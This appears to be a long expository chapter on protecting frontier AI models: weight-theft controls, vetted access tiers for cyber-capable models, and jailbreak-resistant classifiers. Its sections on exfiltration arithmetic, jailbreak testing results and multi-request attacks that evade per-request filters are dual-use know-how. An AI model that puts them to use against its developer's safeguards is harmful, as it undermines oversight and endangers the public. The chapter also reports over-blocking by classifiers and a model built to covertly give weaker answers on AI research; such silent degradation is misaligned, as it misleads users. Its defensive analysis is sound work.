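Anthropic's 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* recommended that nobody at an AI company have standing access to critical systems, and that anyone who needed access ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. By 2025, Anthropic had automated this rule for its model weights. An employee must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically.

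How strict such rules should be depends on the attacker. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. Level 1 protects against amateurs, Level 3 against criminal groups and insiders, Level 4 against routine state operations, and Level 5 against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn Level 5 into detailed requirements. The preliminary draft, from March 2026, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that AI companies could reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

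Under the draft, each developer decides which commands need two people, focusing on operations involving protected models or their keys. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian with the highest of five staff clearances, so two engineers on the release team can't approve each other's requests. The developer may enforce the rule with split keys or approval software.

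Custodians disclose their backgrounds, sit for interviews, undergo new checks every 13 months, and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only they may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a determined state, and they leave open whether governments would have to help.

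### Limits on outgoing data

Suppose an attacker gets past all of this and has a decrypted copy inside the data centre. The attacker still has to get it out, and the weights are very large. If they take up two terabytes and the developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the transfer takes

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 2,000,000 seconds

or about 23 days. At 100 megabytes a second it would take less than six hours.

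The 23 days help only if somebody notices the transfer in that time, and an attacker can shorten them. Storing each weight with a quarter as many bits, which usually reduces quality somewhat, cuts the time to under six days. An attacker who can use ten exits, each with its own limit of one megabyte a second, needs a little over two days for the full file. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined transfers from every place that holds a copy.

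A limit on outgoing data applies to customers' answers as well as to stolen weights. One megabyte a second is roughly a million characters of English text, enough to send 50 characters a second to each of 20,000 people. A popular service needs far more than that, but raising the limit also lets a thief copy the weights faster. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must be sent. They suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer crosses the boundary. Their main use case is a company using its models internally to automate AI research, and the approach looks better suited to that than to a chatbot with a billion users.

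The draft requires hardware to enforce the transfer limit, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it. It also keeps the weights in *weight enclaves*, isolated groups of machines that run only tested and signed code. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and any transfer over the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible. They have not settled how low the limit should be.

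In 2025, Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected to eventually lower them until a thief would find it very hard to finish before staff noticed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still claimed only that the limits made theft slower and easier to detect. The same report listed nine other controls. For example, users of privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject even valid credentials used from an unapproved network.

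A second risk report followed in August. It lists ten controls of the same kinds but redacts caveats about six of them without identifying which six, according to the ai.rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the limits on outgoing data have important exceptions.

Anthropic has also changed its mind about isolated networks. In May, it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) that it doubted they were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow down work, and it planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not focus on physical security, but Anthropic added goals for securing its data centres as it builds more of its own.

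Two of the projects Anthropic considered in February, according to its *Previous goals* (2026), come closer to splitting custody: a study of using secure hardware throughout a model's development, and a pilot in which staff would reach models only through an interface, never through the raw weights. In April the company chose neither for its first round of projects, selecting instead the isolated environments and a way to verify that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Such verification helps to catch an intruder who alters or replaces a model, but not one who copies it.

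### Collusion and insiders

Any two holders in the two-of-three scheme can recover the key and ignore the third. How much the split helps depends on whether the holders would fail together. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of bribing, coercing or hacking any particular holder. With a single holder, the chance of losing the key is 1%. With two of three needed, and each holder's fate independent of the others', it is

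3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. But if all three use the same kind of laptop and the same flaw exposes all of them, the chance could be close to 1% again. Holders who report to the same manager have a similar problem. The outside trustee in the example is useful mainly because the trustee has a different employer and different equipment.

Requiring more people makes collusion harder but raises the chance that too few will be available in an emergency. The draft SL5 standard repeats official US guidance to consider rotating the duty so that the same pair doesn't always work together. It also treats a misaligned AI model as a possible insider, but doesn't yet include measures aimed specifically at that threat.

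The people with the best opportunity to steal the weights can fall outside a company's security target. Anthropic aims to be "highly protected" against most attackers, but its target excludes "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The two-party rule is supposed to check these people's requests. Anthropic (2026) records that the company widened the exclusion in May 2025, the same month it introduced the stronger protections. Before then, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

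The excluded employees still need a second approval, and the limits on outgoing data apply whoever starts the transfer. The exclusion means that Anthropic doesn't claim those controls would be enough. According to ai.rud.is, the August report also says that no leading AI developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

The policy is less clear about cloud staff. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's models on their own clouds, so some of their employees can physically reach machines that process the weights. If those employees count as insiders with access to such systems, the policy's security target does not cover them. Otherwise, Anthropic is claiming strong protection against people it neither hires nor supervises. The wording supports either reading, since it refers to "internal employees" in one place and access to systems in another.

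A technician who can touch a server can't necessarily read what is on it. Large cloud companies design their systems so that their own operators cannot log in to a customer's machine. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access. These controls work well against a curious or careless employee, but they are weaker against someone who can open the server and has a manager's support, because the protection then depends on the hardware.

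### Weaknesses in secure hardware

Attestation works only if the chip's signing key stays secret. Researchers have published many attacks on secure processors. Some measure tiny differences in timing or power use, and others place a device between the processor and its memory. Some of these attacks recovered signing keys. An attacker with such a key could make an ordinary computer produce a convincing attestation report and obtain the data key, even if every custodian was honest.

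Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. They also consider it a gap that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on secure features of the host computer's processor to isolate memory and verify code. Ideally, an AI chip would be safe even if an intruder completely controlled the host it is attached to. The draft therefore recommends that the AI chip control its own memory, decrypt data only internally, and encrypt any data again before the host can read it.

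Signed code does not solve the whole problem either. An intruder who controls the host may be able to extract data by running approved operations in an unapproved order, even though each operation is harmless by itself. Possible remedies include having the chip check the whole sequence, or combining operations into larger units that engineers have verified. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether these would be practical for ordinary training and use. Chip makers would also have to design many of the required features years before anyone could buy them.

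The case for split custody doesn't depend on perfect hardware, however. Many of the physical attacks require time alone with a machine, and guards and a rule that two people must be present make that harder to get. The key service can also accept reports only from chips in the developer's inventory, so that a signing key from a chip bought elsewhere is useless. A thief who has defeated the chip still has to move two terabytes out of the building. These defences fail in different ways, which is a better reason for confidence than the strength of any one of them.

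### Misuse without theft

Split custody does not stop a member of the public from persuading the restricted version of the flaw-finding model to write attack code. This can happen even when the machine has passed attestation, the custodians have done their jobs, and the keys and weights have stayed where they belong. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes people who misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026, which they could do through the ordinary service. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the contractors who got hold of an API key in 2026 used a restricted model without taking its weights.

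An attacker may also copy some of a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them. Splitting custody of keys and weights does not prevent this, because the attacker needs only the answers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in high-risk areas such as coding, hacking or biology. To make the transcripts less useful, the company has a model summarise its reasoning and paraphrase some of the text it writes between tool calls. In the company's tests, these measures clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed.

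Supporters of split custody can accept all of that and still want to protect the weights first, because the developer can still respond to misuse through the service by closing accounts and improving its filters. They can also point to Anthropic's August report, which describes how stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive by making the legitimate service less useful to an attacker. Attackers have little reason to attempt a difficult theft while the service's filters are weak, so a developer should expect more attempts once it succeeds in controlling its service.

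## The case for deciding by who is asking

Suppose two people ask the flaw-finding model for a program that exploits a published flaw in a common web server. One runs such a server and wants to confirm that a repair worked, while the other wants to break into somebody else's. The same program would serve both, so a filter that checks only the request must allow both or block both, however accurate it is. Supporters of vetting therefore want access to depend on who is asking as well as on what they ask for.

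OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. If the user is an ordinary customer, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers something harmless, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. If OpenAI has vetted the user, the same model writes the exploit but won't run it against a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which fewer customers can use, runs the exploit and takes over the test server. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable, so customers at the highest access level mostly get a model that refuses less.

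Anthropic tested how much vetted access changes what users can do with Claude Opus 5.5. The model attempted ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each, at each access level. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user had no special access. They stopped 46 in the lowest vetted tier, where the other four succeeded, and none in the next tier, where the model completed 34. Because the challenges imitate attacks, the 46 blocks don't measure how often the safeguards obstruct ordinary defensive work. But the rise from 0 to 34 shows how much an impostor would gain by passing the vetting for the higher tier.

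### From promoting access to denying it

*Differential access* means shaping who can use a model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. For modest abilities, a developer can promote access by publishing the model, offering discounts or training defenders to use it. For riskier ones, it can manage access by giving vetted users more than the public gets. For abilities that would let a small criminal group carry out attacks that otherwise only a state could, it can deny access by default and make a few exceptions. Defenders can benefit even without access to the model. For example, the model's owner could run a simulated attack on a power company and give the company a report.

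Who should get access depends partly on the model's skill at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute grades this from 0 (none) to 6 (a well-resourced state), and a cautious developer goes by the model's highest grade in any area. It also depends on how safely a defender can handle the model and how many people rely on that defender. A water utility that serves a whole city and has no security staff is a poor candidate for direct access, but its needs are a good reason to give access to the company that supplies its software.

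Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, start by classifying the system. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone may use it anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, with registration and monitoring that tighten as the system becomes more capable. Tier 3 is for the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations may use, under their own names and with full records. A system gets a tier from 1 to 3 for its capability (T_C), its autonomy (T_A), the consequences of failure in its field (T_D), and its declared use and safety record (T_S). The highest one counts:

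T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose the flaw-finding model scores 3 for capability and 2 for both autonomy and consequences, and its developer offers it for teaching, a use that would score 1. Its tier is then T = max(3, 2, 2, 1) = 3, so the teaching use does not lower it. Somebody would still have to decide whether the restricted version, which runs on the same weights behind a filter, counts as a separate system in a lower tier. Toh and Jain would leave such decisions to an independent body, because nobody checks developers who assign their own tiers.

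### Enforcing a tier

The developer needs proof of identity before it can enforce a tier. Under the current terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

The serving software then has to recognise the customer on every request. Programs often identify themselves with an API key, which is in effect a long password, and a stolen key works as well for the thief as for its owner. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes a credential tied to the customer's organisation instead:

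1. The customer writes a rule that links one of its programs to an account with limited rights.
2. When the program needs the model, the customer's own identity system signs a statement of which program it is.
3. Anthropic's platform checks the signature and compares the statement with the rule.
4. The platform issues a token that works for a short time, within that account's rights, and logs the exchange.

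If the customer shuts the program down, its identity system stops signing statements, and nobody has to hunt for old keys.

Each approval also has a scope. By default, customers in Anthropic's programme may work only on their own code, products and infrastructure, and need separate approval to work for clients. Approval loosens only the safeguards on hacking, so a security firm still faces the same biology filters as everyone else. The two higher tiers also limit the number of users. If an organisation exceeds its limit on Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone.

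Together, a time limit and a rate limit cap how many requests a thief can send with a stolen credential. If an account may send 200 requests an hour, a thief who steals a new seven-day key could send 200 × 24 × 7 = 33,600 requests before it expires, but a thief with a one-hour token could send only 200. Anthropic's lowest vetted tier accepts keys that last up to seven days, but will stop accepting them on 15 December 2026.

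Finally, the developer must be able to revoke access. Anthropic, for example, may narrow or withdraw it at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If the servers check whether a customer is still approved only when they issue a token, short-lived tokens also limit how long a firm can keep using the model after losing approval.

### The rights of three users

The table below applies least privilege to three users of the flaw-finding model. The contractor is an outside tester the vetted firm hires for two weeks to examine its payment system. The numbers are invented.

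| | Member of the public | Vetted firm | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Email address | Business registration and named staff | Own vetting and a letter from the firm |
| Model | Restricted version | Full version | Full version |
| Test machine | No access | Run code | Run code |
| Permitted targets | None | The firm's own systems | The payment system |
| Credential | Ordinary login | One-hour token | One-hour token |
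| Requests per hour | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| May add users | No | Its own staff | No |
| Access ends | When the account closes | After a year, unless renewed | After two weeks |

In Lampson's terms, the firm's "query" entry has no copy flag, so the firm can't pass its access to the contractor, and the access office has to make a separate entry for the contractor. Anthropic similarly requires an organisation that relies on outside testers to have the testing firm apply in its own name. If the contractor needs only a list of flaws to repair, the firm's staff can run the model and send the list, so the contractor doesn't need access.

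Knowing who the user is does not establish who owns the target. A vetted firm could use the model to attack a competitor. Anthropic requires in-house red teams, which attack their own organisation to test its defences, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. However, it relies on the customer's word for this. The developer in the example can do better with the test machine by blocking connections to any address the access office has not approved.

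### What Anthropic and OpenAI do now

In April 2026 Anthropic did not plan to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The company judged that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

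In June the programme expanded to more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. Anthropic still wrote then that it lacked safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, so did every other developer. But it released Fable 5 to the public the same month.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers.

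| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Simulated attacks, writing exploits | Simulated attacks on power grids and similar systems |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, reviewed with the US government |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

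Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, but all three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. An independent researcher on a paid plan can now apply for a kind of model that only about 50 organisations could use in April. The customer's tier determines how far Anthropic loosens the safeguards. No tier permits extortion or the mass destruction of data, and Red Team Access still blocks attempts to deploy ransomware.

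OpenAI admitted more people than Anthropic from the start. In February 2026, it introduced automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much shorter list. By August, OpenAI had divided its security service, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported. Blue uses mainline models for common defensive tasks, and Red provides specialised models for more sensitive work. About 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces used Daybreak in early September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026).

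Anthropic was already exempting some customers from its classifiers in 2025, when the classifiers mainly blocked help with biological and chemical weapons. Staff vetted each applicant by hand, checking that the organisation was legitimate, followed the company's policies and kept its own systems secure. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) considers how an attacker might exploit an exemption by getting approved or by stealing an approved customer's key. The company paid outside specialists to watch for black markets in such keys. It thought attempts to exploit exemptions were unlikely to succeed, although people did use Mythos Preview without authorisation in 2026.

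### Small defenders and poorer countries

Vetting favours organisations that have the right paperwork. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a report, contract or client reference from the past year. It must also attest to background checks and organisation-controlled devices. Individuals can't apply for that tier, however skilled they are.

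The companies have responded with funding and indirect access. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for recipients including water systems, community banks and local governments. Help Net Security described the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wanted recipients to use within six months. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the model would soon be part of other companies' security tools, so that small organisations could benefit without passing the vetting themselves. Anthropic also created a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, which people everywhere use.

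These replies do more for small American defenders than for foreign ones. OpenAI's subsidy started in the United States, with partner countries to follow. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons for turning an organisation down, including the legal environment where it operates and the risk that somebody could compel it to share its access. A hospital can't change its country's laws the way it can upgrade its laptops. Governments can also exclude foreigners directly. When US export controls led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's most advanced models in June, security leaders asked for the controls to be lifted, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

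AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic writes the criteria for the two lower tiers, judges the applicants and can expel them, so the powers over vetting are less separate than the case for dividing them would require. Toh and Jain's independent body would help separate them, but it would not by itself make the criteria easier for defenders in poor countries to meet.

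### The cost in privacy

Besides providing identity documents, customers normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that staff can review requests flagged by its software. A security firm may find this harder to accept than showing a passport, because its prompts describe flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and a collection of them would be valuable to a thief.

Most people never face this choice, because they can review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts with the public models. Some organisations are exempt from data retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control. An accrediting body could also check applicants' documents and tell the developer only that the applicants are qualified.

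The exemptions also have drawbacks. If Anthropic keeps no record of what a customer asked, it is less likely to notice misuse later, and monitoring was part of the justification for loosening the filters. Independent researchers are also in a weaker position than large companies, because the planned storage option is for organisations.

### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone can download and run it without being vetted. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of one such model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, so vetting can keep an ability from attackers for only about that long. Toh and Jain concede that their tiers would slow the spread of such abilities and make it more expensive, but would not stop it.

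OpenAI accepts the premise and argues that the delay is valuable. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. The best evidence that a few months matter comes from Project Glasswing. Help Net Security reported that the project's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were of critical or high severity.

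However, those are counts of flaws found, and somebody still has to write each repair and every user has to install it. Once an open model catches up, attackers can find any flaw that remains. The delay is therefore most useful if the vetted defenders include the people who write and distribute repairs, which supports Anthropic's choice to start with companies that make widely used software.

Vetting can remain useful after open models catch up with a closed model, because a newer closed model may have abilities they lack. But a developer should loosen the rules for an older ability once an open model matches it. After that, attackers can download what they need, and the rules mostly hold back defenders who rely on the developer's service.

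## The case for judging each request and answer

Someone who steals a vetted firm's token gets the same answers from the flaw-finding model as the firm does. So does an impostor who gained access with forged papers, or an employee who decides to attack a competitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) predicts that the company will exempt more users from its filters over time, which would give thieves and impostors more accounts to target. People who trust classifiers more than vetting conclude that access controls have to check each request and answer, whoever the user is.

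A filter can't separate a defender from an attacker when both ask for the same exploit, but many requests are easier to judge. Anthropic sorts the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5 receives into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a network to test it | Block |
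| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

A developer can refuse requests for ransomware from everybody, because ransomware is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. For exploits, Anthropic accepts that whether a request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is asking and with what authorisation, so developers need to vet users as well as use classifiers.

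The two dual-use groups are hard to tell apart from the text alone. Fable 5 may look for flaws that other widely available models can find, but it should not look for those that only a model of its class can find. A request to check some code doesn't reveal which kind of flaw the code contains, and the boundary between the groups shifts whenever a competitor releases a better model.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

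An input classifier scores the request before the model starts, and an output classifier scores the answer. Anthropic's first *constitutional classifiers*, from 2025, were one of each. They are named after a written set of rules about what to allow and block, which the company uses to generate training examples. The output classifier scored the answer without the request, however, and some harmful answers look harmless on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the answer together with the request.

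Users usually watch an answer appear, so the classifier can't wait for the end. It scores the request first, then rescores the exchange each time the model adds a batch of text. If the score crosses the threshold, the answer stops, but the user has already seen the earlier part. SAGE avoids this by holding back the whole answer until a checker approves it, which makes the user wait. The developer has little choice but to check each tool call before running it, because a command for the test machine can do harm as soon as it runs.

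The newest version of Anthropic's system also has a *probe*, a detector that uses the model's own internal calculations. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a model computes a large set of intermediate numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results, and a high total suggests harm. If the model has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, the probe needs about

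46 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

Training a detector to judge unfinished answers is difficult because each training label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with the same polite sentences as a harmless one. If every token counted equally in training, the detector would learn to score those sentences as equally likely to be harmful or harmless. When Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe for this task, they gave the most weight to the tokens where it was most confident of harm, so that it could score the opening as harmless and still react to what followed. They also averaged its score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not cause an answer to be cut off.

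### After a classifier raises an alarm

SAGE can refuse a request, give a limited answer, or send a doubtful case to a human reviewer. The policy engine sends a case for review if its uncertainty is above a set limit, or if the two safest responses have almost the same estimated risk. If nobody has authorised a review, it refuses and suggests a safe alternative. Human review works only for a small share of traffic. On a service with 100 million requests a day, a classifier that flagged 0.05% of them would give reviewers 50,000 cases a day.

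At launch, Fable 5's classifiers instead sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic considered this far better for the user than a refusal, and more than 95% of sessions in its early data involved no switch. In the flaw-finding example, a weaker model could still explain how to install a patch, even if it could not write the exploit. Routing is only as safe as the weaker model, so that model needs its own safeguards.

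Anthropic's apps switch automatically and tell the user. Software that calls the model directly gets a block and a reason by default, though its developer can choose automatic switching instead, according to the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026), which Anthropic corrected two days after launch. One correction concerned requests about building frontier AI models. Fable 5 was originally going to give less effective answers to these without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Telling users about a block helps attackers find the boundary, but honest users who aren't told about a safeguard get worse answers and have no reason to look elsewhere.

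Routing also makes a model harder to evaluate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests to make coordinated attacks more expensive. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users pay for requests that the biology, distillation and frontier-AI classifiers block before any answer appears. False alarms are rarest in those areas. Requests that other classifiers block at that stage are free.

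### How well the classifiers work

In 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack an early version of its classifiers. Participants looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards on most questions in a subject. Anthropic reported that May that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four of them got past on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. A version from the same year refused 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23% to computing costs.

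Cunningham and colleagues tested four newer arrangements in a similar way. They paid outside testers to seek answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A grading program compared each answer with one from an unprotected model, and the answer counted as a success if it covered at least half as many of the important points. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions qualified as a high-risk vulnerability.

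| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A newer classifier and more efficient software cut the compute needed for the exchange classifier to about a third. Much of the remaining saving comes from running the most compute-intensive classifier on only some exchanges. In the cascade, a lighter classifier screens all exchanges and sends about 10% to a better one. In the last system, the probe does the screening and sends on about 5.5%. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system. Their one serious success took 30 hours, and nobody got all eight answers.

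One success is too few to show that the last system is safer than the exchange classifier alone. At the exchange classifier's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about two. The improvement over the input and output classifiers is clearer. At their rate, the 993,000 attempts on the three later systems would have produced about 19 high-risk vulnerabilities, but the testers found eight. This comparison is still rough, because the systems protected different Claude models and the questions and payments changed.

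The result also depends on who attacks. No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the programme did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. Two techniques that had worked against the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

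The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the last system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That system screened only for help with weapons of mass destruction. Fable 5's classifiers cover much more and at launch affected up to 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but broader coverage clearly interrupted more people.

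Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's threshold to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the classifier would still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this buffer a safety margin and describes an attack that, in the company's view, stayed within it. Amazon researchers had persuaded the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Every weaker model that Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. A retrained classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often.

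Other testers had little success with Fable 5. A public programme of about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones for simpler tasks, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. A few outside partners got past the safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first test. Anthropic thinks preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible, so it also relies on repairing the classifiers quickly. In its February risk report, the company admitted that repairs to the weapons classifiers had taken longer than it hoped.

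The false alarms were worst in biology, where the classifier blocked almost every question when Fable 5 launched. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions. Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but did not give a miss rate. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than people asking about their lab results. In September, some users could also expect about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

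All these results apply only where the classifiers are running, which they were not on some platforms for Anthropic's contractors.

### When every detector misses

A developer that adds a second detector needs to know how much protection it provides. Eslamimehr derived three upper bounds on the chance that all the detectors miss the same dangerous request. For example, one detector might miss 5% of dangerous requests and another 2%.

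If their misses are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If nobody knows how the detectors' misses are related, the upper bound on the share of requests that both miss is 2%, because the better detector misses at most 2% of the total. The true figure could be that high, since the weaker detector might miss everything the better one misses and so add no protection.

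The third bound assumes that a shared fault sometimes affects both detectors. Perhaps the same gap in their training data leaves them both blind to a certain kind of request. Let the fault have a probability of 1%, and assume the worst, that both detectors always miss when it occurs. In the other 99% of cases they miss 5% and 2% independently, so the bound is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099, or about 1.1%

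A third detector that misses 10% of dangerous requests reduces the 0.001 to 0.0001, and the bound falls to about 1.01%. More detectors can shrink that term almost to zero, but the shared fault defeats them too, so its 1% remains. A developer that needs a guarantee of 0.5% therefore has to make the shared fault rarer. Eslamimehr recommends detectors from different vendors, with different training data and methods.

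A moderate correlation between the two detectors' misses is similarly harmful. At a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means unrelated, the chance that both miss rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that combining different kinds of detectors helps. Their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and one classifier together stopped more attacks than the two classifiers did.

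However, the three bounds assume that any one detector can block a request by itself. In Anthropic's newest system, the exchange classifier doesn't run on requests that the probe scores as safe, so any harmful request the probe misses gets through. When the classifier does run, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so a low score from one can cancel a high score from the other. SAGE prevents this by keeping the highest score, but then a false alarm from either detector is enough to block a harmless request. Since the bounds don't cover Anthropic's arrangement, the evidence for it has to come from testing it with attacks.

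SAGE's own experiment also does not provide real miss rates, because it tested ten commercial models without SAGE's detectors. The eight models with enough data received harmful-compliance scores between 0 and 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 449 of 1,588 judging attempts succeeded, and more than half of the 794 replies received no score.

### Harm built up over many requests

Even a very low miss rate gives a persistent attacker a good chance of eventually getting through. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer can counter this by noticing the blocked attempts and closing the account.

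An attacker who never triggers a block is harder to notice. Someone planning to attack a router might ask how it stores its settings, what an error message means, and how to write a program that sends it unusual data. Students and engineers ask such questions every day, and a classifier that sees them one at a time has little reason to stop any of them. In its risk report, Anthropic considers this route to a biological weapon unlikely because it designed its classifiers to limit it. In the tests with eight fixed questions, the testers were trying to get complete answers to openly dangerous questions, so those tests didn't measure this route.

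SAGE keeps a running score for each session:

E_t = ρ × E_(t−1) + w_t × r_t

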